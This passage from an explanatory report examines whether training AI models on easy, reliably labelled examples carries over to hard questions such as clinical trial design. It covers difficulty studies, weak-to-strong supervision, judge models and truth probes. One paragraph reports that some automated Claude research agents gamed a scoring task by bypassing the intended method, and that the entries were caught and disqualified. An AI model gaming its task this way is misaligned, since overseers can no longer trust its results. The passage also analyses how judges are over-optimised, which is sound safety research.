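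One explanation is that the examples only show the model how to set out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. If only format mattered, these should have worked as well as real examples. Scores varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the researchers rejected the explanation for the college questions and the trivia. They did not run this test on the word problems, where format may matter more. Across word problems of all difficulties, the model scored 5% without examples and 56% with eight. Eight examples are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, but they could have taught it to write out its working.

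Easy examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college test questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Model size made little difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining text, so the models may have remembered some answers instead of generalising to them. Every hard question in their tests also had a known answer, and they warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems.

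### Ten grades of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion. They took difficulty from how models actually perform, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

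P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Software then finds the values of θ and β that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. The test-takers were language models, 4,354 to 5,870 per dataset, whose answers came from a public leaderboard. The ranking of questions barely changed when the researchers used only a random quarter of the models, so it does not depend on a few unusual ones.

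The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared each score with the same model's score before this training. Most of the improvement appeared in bins close to the training bin. On a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, scores sometimes fell below their level before training. This happened in both directions. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones.

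Burns and colleagues had found something similar in chess, using puzzles with difficulty ratings based on how well people had done on them. The researchers trained models on up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1,300, and labelled each puzzle with its correct first move. The trained models beat the untrained ones on average, and the improvement often reached puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse, which the average score alone would not have shown.

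### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure generalisation. Kordi and colleagues report the change from the untrained score and leave out cases in which a model trains and tests on the same bin. Their results therefore do not directly show what hard labels would have achieved, and readers cannot calculate an SGR from them. Both studies used the school science questions, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin. Easy examples can be nearly as good as hard ones even when neither helps much, and if hard labels add almost nothing, the SGR is close to zero divided by zero.

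Hase and colleagues also relied mainly on a base model, which has only been pretrained, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. If easy examples work by drawing out what a model knows, they should help less when the model's developers have already done much of that work. A sponsor today would almost certainly start from the second kind of model, so the smaller gains Kordi and colleagues found may be the better guide.

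Differences in how the studies defined difficulty cannot fully explain the disagreement, though Kordi and colleagues give them as one reason. They found that most human measures of difficulty were nearly unrelated to their own, so a set that people call hard may contain many questions that models find easy. But Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' performance and still found high SGR, and the hardest chess puzzles showed no benefit even though the ratings came from human players.

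The width of the gap between easy and hard questions fits the evidence better. Most of Hase and colleagues' tests divide questions into two or three broad groups, so fairly similar questions can fall on either side of the line. Ten bins allow much longer jumps in difficulty, as does a chess test that goes from ratings below 1,300 to ratings above 2,000. When Hase and colleagues tried a long jump, from third grade to college, they also saw a decline. The studies all show a decline over long jumps, but they differ on how soon it starts and how far it goes.

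The training method probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues trained every parameter over five passes through the examples, which changes a model far more than putting ten examples in a prompt. On one set of competition mathematics problems, training on the dataset's own solutions made all their models much worse, so they had to use solutions written in the models' own style instead. Even entirely correct labels can make a model worse if their style leads it away from the way it reasons best.

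Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the effect of the training method more directly. They generated artificial arithmetic and logic problems, trained small models on the easier levels, and tested them on harder ones. Some models learned by imitating written solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning generally helped on the harder levels. After a model with a billion parameters trained this way on problems of one to five steps, its accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60%. Imitation sometimes made models worse at harder problems than they had been before training. Mordig and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model the particular forms of the training problems, while reinforcement learning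 encourages it to search for an answer. They also found no consistent advantage in presenting examples in order of difficulty rather than at random, so a developer need not spend much effort on sequencing.

Reinforcement learning on easy examples does not guarantee improvement on hard ones. Mordig and colleagues generally saw improvement only when the model already had some ability at the task. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on a mix of 256 easy and 256 hard problems and measured how many of the hard ones it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. The easy problems sped up progress at first, but the model levelled off at a lower score than when it trained on the hard problems alone. This fits the idea that easy examples mostly elicit abilities a model already has.

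No study has varied all these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement. The yardstick and the starting model probably account for much of the apparent contradiction, and the width of the gap and the training method for most of the rest. Kordi and colleagues also cite work by Sun and others suggesting that judge models may generalise from easy to hard problems even when models that write the answers do not.

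### Clean easy labels or noisy hard ones

A developer could instead ask experts to label the hard cases and accept that some labels will be wrong. Hase and colleagues compared the two choices, first assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard examples cost as much as 40 easy ones. For equal spending, the easy examples gave better results on the hard test more often than not. Then they assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often. On the college questions, easy examples gave better results once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones were wrong. Error rates of that size are plausible, given how often specialists get hard physics problems wrong.

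The second experiment varied how many labels were wrong, but the kind of error matters too. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. When the errors were random, a model trained on the labels could become much more accurate than the labels themselves, because only the correct labels shared a pattern it could learn. When the errors followed a pattern that the model could easily reproduce, it learned them too and ended up barely more accurate than its labels.

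Expert labels on trial designs are likely to contain errors of the second kind. The planners of most of the Dutch trials expected too large an effect, and planners who do this routinely all err in the same direction. More of their labels would only make the habit easier to learn. The 20% threshold could therefore be too generous to expert labels. The sponsor could not check whether the labels meet it anyway, because nobody knows what share of experts' endpoint choices is wrong.

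Burns and colleagues studied noisy labels on a larger scale. In their main experiments, a small model stands in for the fallible expert. They train it on correct labels, let it label new examples, and train a much stronger model on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the strong model ends up more accurate than the weak one. Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

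PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

PGR resembles SGR, but it measures improvement from the weak supervisor's score instead of the strong model's untrained score. Suppose experts are right 60% of the time and the untrained model 70%. Training the model on the experts' labels gives 69%, and training it on correct labels would give 75%. The PGR is 9/15, or 60%, even though training on the experts' labels made the model slightly worse. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained by much weaker ones sometimes did worse than the same models without that training.

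The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, the PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the model it trained. The PGR was usually about 10% when judge models were trained to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This task is probably the closest of the three to comparing two trial designs, because it also asks for an overall judgement on long answers.

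Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the strong model for staying confident in its own answers when they conflicted with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In *weak to strong*, a follow-up by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, none of three changes to the training objective was convincingly better than ordinary training. The method is also dangerous for the sponsor, because a model with a mistaken habit from old trial records would become more confident in that habit.

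Deciding when to stop training is another difficulty, because the strong models often improved at first and then began to pick up their supervisors' errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much results can improve when correct answers are available. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. According to Anthropic, these methods included training only on labels that the weak model was confident about and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days running experiments, sharing their findings and submitting each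 idea to a server that returned its PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

That method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks it had not been developed on, and 0.47 on coding tasks. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the automated researchers also looked for ways around the task. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

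A developer of a trial-design system could not run this search on the real task, because the server needs correct answers to calculate a PGR. The search would have to use tasks with known answers, and the coding results suggest that a method chosen this way may lose much of its advantage on a different kind of task, or even do harm.

Easy and hard labels can be combined. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) reports that a mixture of a few high-quality labels and many low-quality ones can beat either alone for the same money. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small network to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which weak labels to trust. The paper notes that confident wrong labels do the most damage when the new cases differ from the training cases, which is the sponsor's situation. A sensible mixture for the sponsor might be several hundred clean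 easy cases and a few dozen hard ones that a panel has debated at length, with its disagreements recorded. Nobody has tested such a mixture on trials.

### Easy sets for the sponsor's drug

Textbook sample-size problems are the most obvious easy set. One of them appears among Kordi and colleagues' examples of questions that people and models rate differently. It asks how many people a pollster must survey to estimate a candidate's share of the vote to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The formula gives

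n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.025² ≈ 1,536.6,

so the answer is 1,537. The dataset classes this as a high-school question, but it fell in the hardest of the ten bins for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The options included both 1,536 and 1,537, so a model could have known the formula and lost the mark by rounding down. Those models are old by now, and current ones may well get it right. The example still shows that a question can be trivial to label and hard for a model, for a reason that has nothing to do with designing studies.

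A developer might therefore want to sort candidate questions by how often the model solves them, but sorting them reliably takes many attempts per question. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that 8 to 16 attempts per problem gave agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73 on which problems were hard, and projected that agreement of 0.90 would need 242 attempts.

The bigger worry about textbook problems is that they train the wrong skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, with reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, where a judge model scores them. Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but the benefit was much weaker in the other direction. Gains on open-ended tasks required a judge model and grew as the training requests became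 more open-ended, while gains from training with an automatic checker levelled off whatever the requests were. Other judge models assessed the open-ended answers, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that judge models share. Even so, training on thousands of sample-size calculations looks like poor preparation for choosing an endpoint.

An easy set can also include fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as writing, an example from Bowkis and colleagues. In trial design, the nearest equivalent may be finding a serious mistake in a protocol. A developer could add a flaw to a sound protocol, such as an endpoint that needs two years of observation in a trial that lasts one. The label would be reliable because the developer put the flaw there. To find it, the model would have to read the whole design and see how the parts fit together, as it would for the sponsor.

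Settled dose-finding cases from the *TrialDesignBench* decision tree are closer still to the sponsor's first question. Few of them balance benefit and harm, so a developer would have to add more that do, or the model may learn the old aim along with the method. In the comparison of the main candidates below, the distances are inferred, because no one has measured how well training on any of these sets carries over.

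| Easy set | Why the labels are reliable | What it shares with the sponsor's request | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook sample-size problems | Software can check the answer | The final calculation | Which effect to assume, and nearly everything else; the most distant |
| Simulated comparisons of dose-finding methods | Thousands of simulated trials give the answer | The choice of method in a stated scenario | Which scenario is realistic |
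| Protocols with a planted mistake | The developer knows the mistake | Reading a whole design and noticing conflicts | Choosing between two designs that are both sound |
| Settled dose-finding cases | Experts agree after rechecking | The same kind of decision, from similar documents | Drugs and aims that the rules do not cover; the closest for dose-finding |

An easy example can be close to the sponsor's questions in one respect and far from them in another. A settled dose-finding case resembles the sponsor's first question but has almost nothing to do with the comparator. A planted mistake about the comparator is closer in subject, but the model has to reject a bad option, while the sponsor needs a choice between reasonable ones. The school-grade experiments varied difficulty within science and mathematics, whereas a developer who moves from arithmetic to endpoints also changes the kind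 of task. There is little reason to expect an SGR of 70% or more to hold when both difficulty and the kind of task change.

The number of examples needed depends on the method. Hase and colleagues needed only ten in a prompt or 160 for light training. When Kordi and colleagues adjusted every parameter using bins of fewer than 55 examples, the models showed no meaningful sign of learning the task. A developer with a few hundred well-checked cases would do better to start with prompts or light training, which are also less likely to damage the model's existing abilities.

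Before relying on the model, the developer can test how well training on easy cases carries over to harder cases that experts can still label. Among the dose-finding cases, the easier ones would be trials whose documents state every fact the tree needs, and the harder ones would be trials where an expert had to work out, for example, whether side effects might appear too late to wait for. Both groups have labels, so the developer can train one version of the model on the easier cases and another on some of the harder ones, then test both versions and the untrained model on the remaining harder cases. With 150 test cases and scores around 60%, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points. If training on hard labels added 15 points and training on easy labels added 12, a 4-point error in the easy score alone would move the SGR from 80% to 53% or 107%. The test is therefore precise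 enough to detect a complete failure to carry over, but not to distinguish a good easy set from a mediocre one.

A low score would be a strong reason to stop, since a model that cannot generalise from simple dose-finding cases to complicated ones is unlikely to generalise to a drug that no rule covers. A high score would support using the model for dose-finding questions of similar difficulty. It would be very weak evidence that the model can choose the endpoint well, because none of these easy sets includes a choice between length and quality of life.

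## Training a model to recommend or to judge recommendations

A developer can use an easy set to train a model to write trial designs, or to train a judge model to score another model's designs. Much of the hope for easy-to-hard generalisation is based on training a judge, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Whether the judge helps the sponsor depends on what it has learned to reward and how heavily the developer relies on its scores.

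### What each method changes

The simplest method is to put solved examples in the prompt. The examples affect only the answer to that prompt, so a developer can replace them on the day a regulator changes its advice.

A linear probe also leaves the model unchanged. The developer shows the model labelled statements, such as "this trial is long enough to measure its endpoint", records the activations for each one, and fits weights that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. The score of a new statement is

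score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b,

where each *a* is an activation, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.8, −0.3 and 1.1, with weights of 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, and *b* = 0. The score would be 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, which 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts into a 76% probability that the statement is true. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. Contrast-consistent search, a related method, looks for the weights without any labels.

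Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters or adds a small trainable module to them. The developer can use imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning. Preference training can work directly from pairs of answers, without a judge model.

A judge model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained model, with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Its training data must include bad answers as well as good ones. The model that writes the designs doesn't change unless the developer then trains it on the judge's scores.

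The amounts of data below are rough guides from experiments on exam questions, mathematics and code.

| Method | What it changes | Labelled data | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing permanent | About ten solved cases | As a first attempt, or when the rules may soon change |
| Linear probe | Nothing in the model; adds a small classifier | One or two hundred true and false statements | For yes/no questions, if the developer has access to the activations |
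| Fine-tuning | The parameters or an add-on module | Hundreds to tens of thousands of cases | When prompting falls well short and good cases are plentiful |
| Judge model | Nothing in the writing model at first | Thousands of good and bad answers, ideally with each step marked | When people can recognise a good answer more easily than write one |

### Why judging might carry further

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step solution without a mistake only 36% of the time. A judge with the same knowledge only has to notice the wrong step, and a single step in a hard problem may look much like a step in an easy one. A judge can also score answers to hard questions that nobody has labelled, which a program that compares answers with a key cannot do.

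Mathematics suits this argument unusually well, because a conclusion is right if every step is valid. A trial protocol can have a measurable endpoint, an acceptable comparator and a correctly calculated sample size and still be the wrong trial to run. Judging the whole protocol takes much the same forecasts about the drug and the patients as designing it. The advantage of judging is therefore probably large for finding conflicts within a protocol and for single questions in a dose-finding decision tree, and small for the choice of endpoint, though no one has measured it for any of these.

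### Labels for the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on judges in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, which has 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The models could learn from worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but could see only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The test set, MATH500, has 500 problems from all five levels.

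The researchers trained three kinds of judge on the easy levels. An outcome judge learned from whether the final answer was right, a process judge learned from labels on each step, and a combined judge learned from both. On balanced test sets, the process judge correctly classified 80% of steps but only 64% of whole solutions. The outcome judge correctly classified 64% of steps and 72% of solutions, and the combined judge 80% and 74%. The combined judge was also the best at choosing between solutions when people had labelled the steps, but it had no clear benefit when software had estimated the step labels from final answers.

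For dose-finding, the questions in a decision tree could serve as the steps that a process judge checks. If a model misread both the trial's aim and its recruitment rate but still reached the right class of method, an outcome judge would reward it, while a process judge would mark both mistakes.

Sun and colleagues used the judges' scores in three ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* solutions and the judge picks the one with the highest score. In weighted voting, software adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, training uses the scores as rewards to update the model's parameters.

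In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that the robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The robot covers 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10 metres. But 139 of the model's solutions muddled the units and gave 36, while only 99 gave 10, so an ordinary majority vote would have chosen 36. Weighted voting chose 10 because the judge's scores for the solutions that gave 10 added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for those that gave 36.

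This use of the judge produced the paper's best result. A model with 34 billion parameters, trained only on the easy levels, scored 24.8% with a single answer and 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. Weighted voting over 1,024 solutions raised this to 52.5%. Some of the gain from weighted voting may come from sampling four times as many solutions, but Sun and colleagues also compared the two voting methods with equal numbers of samples and found that the judge helped, especially on the harder levels.

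The evidence from reinforcement learning is much weaker. The paper's headline result is that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%, beating the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all difficulty levels, but the results by level are less encouraging.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
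| Imitation of solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy questions, with an answer key | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all questions, with an answer key for all | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all questions, with a judge and an answer key for the easy ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Preference training on easy questions only, with a judge and an answer key | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

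The scores imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Reinforcement learning with the judge solved 23 more easy problems than imitation of easy solutions did, but only three more hard ones (42 instead of 39), a difference that chance could easily explain. Preference training reached the same scores without using any hard questions, so the judge's ability to score hard answers may have contributed nothing to the main result. Training on correct answers to the hard problems didn't help either, so an SGR would mean little here, and Sun and colleagues did not report one. They also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels, which requires labels for the hard ones.

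Sun and colleagues' method also worked on programming problems. After training on introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.2% of the problems in a mixed test with one attempt at each, and 13.0% when a judge chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 21.4% of the problems, so the judge often chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. In mathematics, the judges generalised worst on counting and probability, the part of the benchmark closest to trial statistics.

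These scores are now very old. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 71.6% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning and up to 83.2% after. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore no longer a good substitute for problems that are too hard for a model. A web page titled *Dataset* shows that models with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on more than 99% of MATH500 problems. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but for models like these the main difficulty is picking out the right answer. If the same is true of trial designs, the sponsor's model may already write good protocols occasionally, and a reliable judge would help more than a model that writes better protocols.

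### How selection magnifies a judge's mistake

Sun and colleagues found that best-of-*n* selection did worse than weighted voting, and they suspect over-optimisation of the judge. Over-optimisation happens when a search for high scores finds answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly instead of good answers.

In an invented example, a model drafts trial protocols for the sponsor's tablet. Of these drafts, 55% are sound, 40% have obvious flaws, and 5% follow a familiar chemotherapy template and include only three weeks of patient monitoring, which is too short to catch the tablet's late side effects. The judge, trained on old protocols, gives two points to drafts that follow the template, one to sound drafts and none to obviously flawed ones.

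Best-of-*n* selection picks a sound protocol only if none of the *n* drafts uses the template and at least one of them is sound. The probability is

P(sound) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.40ⁿ,

because 0.95ⁿ is the chance that no draft uses the template, and 0.40ⁿ is the chance that every draft is obviously flawed.

| Number of drafts | Chance that the chosen protocol is sound | Average score of the chosen protocol |
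|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.16 |
| 16 | 44% | 1.56 |
| 64 | 4% | 1.96 |

With four drafts, the judge helps because it rejects those with obvious flaws and the template seldom appears among them. With 64, the template almost always appears and the judge chooses it. The average score keeps rising as the number of drafts increases, so a developer who monitored only the scores would think the system was still improving.

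Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Under the idealised formula used to describe sycophancy, the share of sound drafts rises from 55% to 66% at a training strength of β = 1, then falls to 35% at β = 3 and 7% at β = 5.

Weighted voting protects against this mistake only if enough of the sound drafts propose the same design. In a large sample, the sound drafts together receive 0.55 points per draft sampled, and the template receives 0.10. If all the sound drafts propose one design, it wins easily. If they are spread evenly over six designs, each design receives about 0.09 and the template wins. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all reach the same answer, but good trial designs can differ, so voting suits a narrow choice, such as the class of dose-finding method, better than a whole protocol.

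Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, argue that judges which output only a number are prone to exploitation because they don't reason before they score. Their judge writes out its reasoning and then compares several answers. Training it on answers from the model it was judging worked better than prompting a larger model to judge. For the sponsor's judge, an obvious repair is to plant mistakes in protocols that follow the familiar template, so that the template no longer predicts a good label. This works only for habits the developer already suspects.

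### Imitation and preference training outside mathematics

*MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with preference training on linting, the task of checking code against rules of good practice, which has something in common with reviewing a protocol. Some rules are easy to check automatically, such as a ban on writing passwords into the code. Others depend on what the code is for. For example, Python's `random.choice` function is fine for picking a quiz question but unsafe for generating a password.

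The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 examples labelled by a linter, covering 50 rules, and tested it on 536 examples involving practices the linter could not check. Each prompt included a written description of the rule. In the imitation stage, the model learned to reproduce the linter's reports. For preference training, it wrote five reports on each file, a program scored them against the linter's, and the model learned to favour the better report in each pair.

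Recall is the share of violations that the model found. The F-score combines recall with precision, the share of its warnings that were right.

| Stage | Recall, rules seen in training | Recall, very different easy rules | F-score, hard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 29% | 26% |
| After imitation | 75% | 27% | 14% |
| After preference training | 100% | 81% | 70% |

Imitation taught the model little beyond the rules it had seen. It made the model worse on the hard rules, although a smaller Llama model improved slightly at this stage. Preference training used labels from the same linter, but the improvement carried over to rules the model had never seen. The comparison isn't entirely even, because preference training came after imitation and built on it. When the researchers skipped imitation in one test, the model scored close to zero because many of its reports broke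 the required format.

The result fits the experiments on artificial arithmetic, where imitation was also the less reliable method. Similarly, in *Where and What to Reward?*, imitating 5,000 worked solutions lowered the model's MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%, while reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems with an answer key raised it to 79.8%.

The written rule mattered as much as the training method. When Naik and colleagues trained the model on the same examples but replaced the rule with a general request to find problems, it scored zero on the hard rules. A developer of a trial-design system might likewise put the current guidance in every prompt and train the model to apply whatever guidance it receives. If this worked for trials, the developer could respond to a change in FDA policy by updating the guidance in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

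Sponsors should be cautious about these results. The model wrongly flagged 24.5% of the examples that had no violation. At that rate, it would raise about seven false alarms on a protocol with 30 sound decisions. A version that wrote out its reasoning wrongly flagged only 5.1%, but it found half of the violations, while the first version found 70%. The "hard" rules were hard only for a linter. Human annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the experiment can't show what happens when experts are unsure.

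### Whether checkable tasks can teach uncheckable ones

Some researchers think developers may not need an easy set that resembles trial design. They expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce skills that carry over to tasks nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a source of this claim.

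There is a reasonable case that training on problems with checkable answers will help a model make recommendations experts cannot check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a developer who can check an answer doesn't have to show the model how to reach it, so the model can discover methods no one demonstrated. Some of what it learns this way clearly carries over to other kinds of task. In *Where and What to Reward?*, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised a model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming.

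Developers can also make more tasks checkable. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as summarising into a game in which the software secretly makes one player a spy. Players earn rewards for attracting less suspicion and for identifying the spy. Because the software knows who the spy is, it has a completely reliable label for that, but not for which summary was best, which the paper accepts no program can check.

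Aggarwal and colleagues took a more direct route by training a judge on tasks with checkable answers, then using its verdicts to train other models, including on instruction-following tasks that no program can check. Those models did better than models trained with ordinary judges or rule-based checkers. This is good evidence that a judge's skill can extend beyond the tasks it was trained on. However, people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one on the final tasks.

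Bowkis and colleagues make much the same distinction in their reply to the optimistic claim that training on checkable tasks carries over to others. Models write well although writing has no answer key, but developers train them on similar tasks with human feedback or with the models' critiques of their own work. That training is a better explanation for their skill at writing than carry-over from mathematics. It depends on people being able to judge writing reliably, so it would fail where human judgement is systematically flawed, as it may well be for the sponsor's choice of endpoint.

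*Where and What to Reward?* has the most careful test of whether training carries over to open-ended tasks. It kept the training method and the number of prompts fixed. Judge models scored the open-ended answers by their win rate against a reference model's answers.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 29.9% | 64.2% |
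| Questions from many subjects, with an answer checker | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Open-ended requests, with a judge model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

On one test, training on checkable mathematics achieved about 45% of the improvement that open-ended training did, and on the other it achieved 71%. This carry-over is substantial and is some evidence for the optimistic claim. However, the starting model had only been pretrained, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer requests properly.

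The claim also requires gains to keep growing as developers add more checkable tasks, but the results are discouraging. Moving from mathematics to many subjects added only five points on one test and two on the other. A separate model, trained with the same kind of checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% and 65.0%, no better than the models trained on 5,000 prompts. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same plateau, though much larger models might behave differently.

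### Learning from trials that have reported results

Completed trials provide labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the design. *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on completed trials to predict whether one arm of a drug trial would do significantly better than another.

Their method starts from a similar past trial with a known result and turns it into the new trial in four steps, changing first the number of patients, then the treatment, then the outcome measure and finally the eligibility criteria. At each step, a model predicts how that change would affect the result if everything else stayed the same. The method does this for up to seven past trials and averages the predictions.

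The training data came from 14,000 randomised drug trials, which provide good examples for two of the four steps. Two arms of one trial differ mainly in treatment, which gave 57,000 pairs of results, and two outcomes in the same arm differ only in what the trial measured, which gave 82,000. But sponsors don't run the same trial twice with a different number of patients or different eligibility criteria, so GPT-5 generated all the training examples for the other two steps, 45,000 for each.

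The test had 701 questions about trials that had released no results before 31 August 2025, a date after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. Four 12-billion-parameter models trained with the full stepwise method together scored 81.2 on macro-F1, which averages the F-scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The same base model scored 56.9 when trained to predict results directly, and 63.2 when trained to go from one past trial to the new one in a single step. Changing one thing at a time evidently helps, but by how much is less certain, because the full method also averaged seven past trials and had more training examples. Without extra training, GPT-5 scored 69.4 when asked directly and 80.8 with the stepwise method.

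This is the closest published attempt to train on labelled trials and test on questions whose answers were unknown at the time. It is still far from recommending designs, because the model predicts the outcome of a trial someone else designed, and the label depends heavily on whether the drug works. If the sponsor asked the model for the design most likely to succeed, it could recommend a weak comparator or an endpoint that is easy to improve. A wider search would make this more likely, as with the chemotherapy template.

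The method also suits some of the sponsor's questions better than others. Zheng and colleagues trained only on randomised trials with at least 50 patients, which excludes most dose-finding trials. The model learned about changing a trial's size entirely from GPT-5's guesses. The model could predict the result for each of two endpoints, but not which result would matter more to patients.

The method might be most useful for checking the effect that a sponsor assumes in a sample-size calculation, because it predicts a result for each arm before it answers yes or no. But the study scored only the final answers, so it is unclear whether the predicted numbers are accurate enough to tell a response rate of 40% from one of 45%.

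## Failures that the easy examples do not reveal

A model can answer every easy question correctly and still answer the hard ones by the wrong rule. For example, if an authority would endorse every correct answer in the easy set, the labels don't distinguish a model that has learned to answer correctly from one that has learned to agree with the authority. Canavan and colleagues built test sets in which rules like these give different answers, and tried both easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels. No method did well on all the test sets. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. The sponsor doesn't have them, so the same mistakes would be silent failures, meaning errors that no available check reveals.

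### Ways to get true answers out of a model

The methods Canavan and colleagues compared give each statement a truth score without letting the model write out any reasoning first. In the prompting methods, the model reads a claim followed by the words "I think this claim is", and the score compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. If these are 60% and 20%, the score is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1.

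The probing methods add "yes" to one copy of a question and "no" to another, and a probe scores the difference between the model's activations on the two. The easy-to-hard probe learned its weights from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hope was that the activation patterns that separate true comparisons from false ones would also separate right answers from wrong ones on harder questions.

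Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on the hard questions themselves, without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right. If the probe gives "yes" a probability p⁺ and "no" a probability p⁻, then in the method's original form training tries to minimise

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for the two answers give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both is consistent but hedges, so the loss is 0.25. Neither term measures truth, so a probe that always gives 1 to the sponsor's preferred answer and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, the same as a probe that always gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other.

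A related method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations vary most, and treats it as the direction of truth.

The search for mutually consistent labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* is called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It scores a set of labels by

U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

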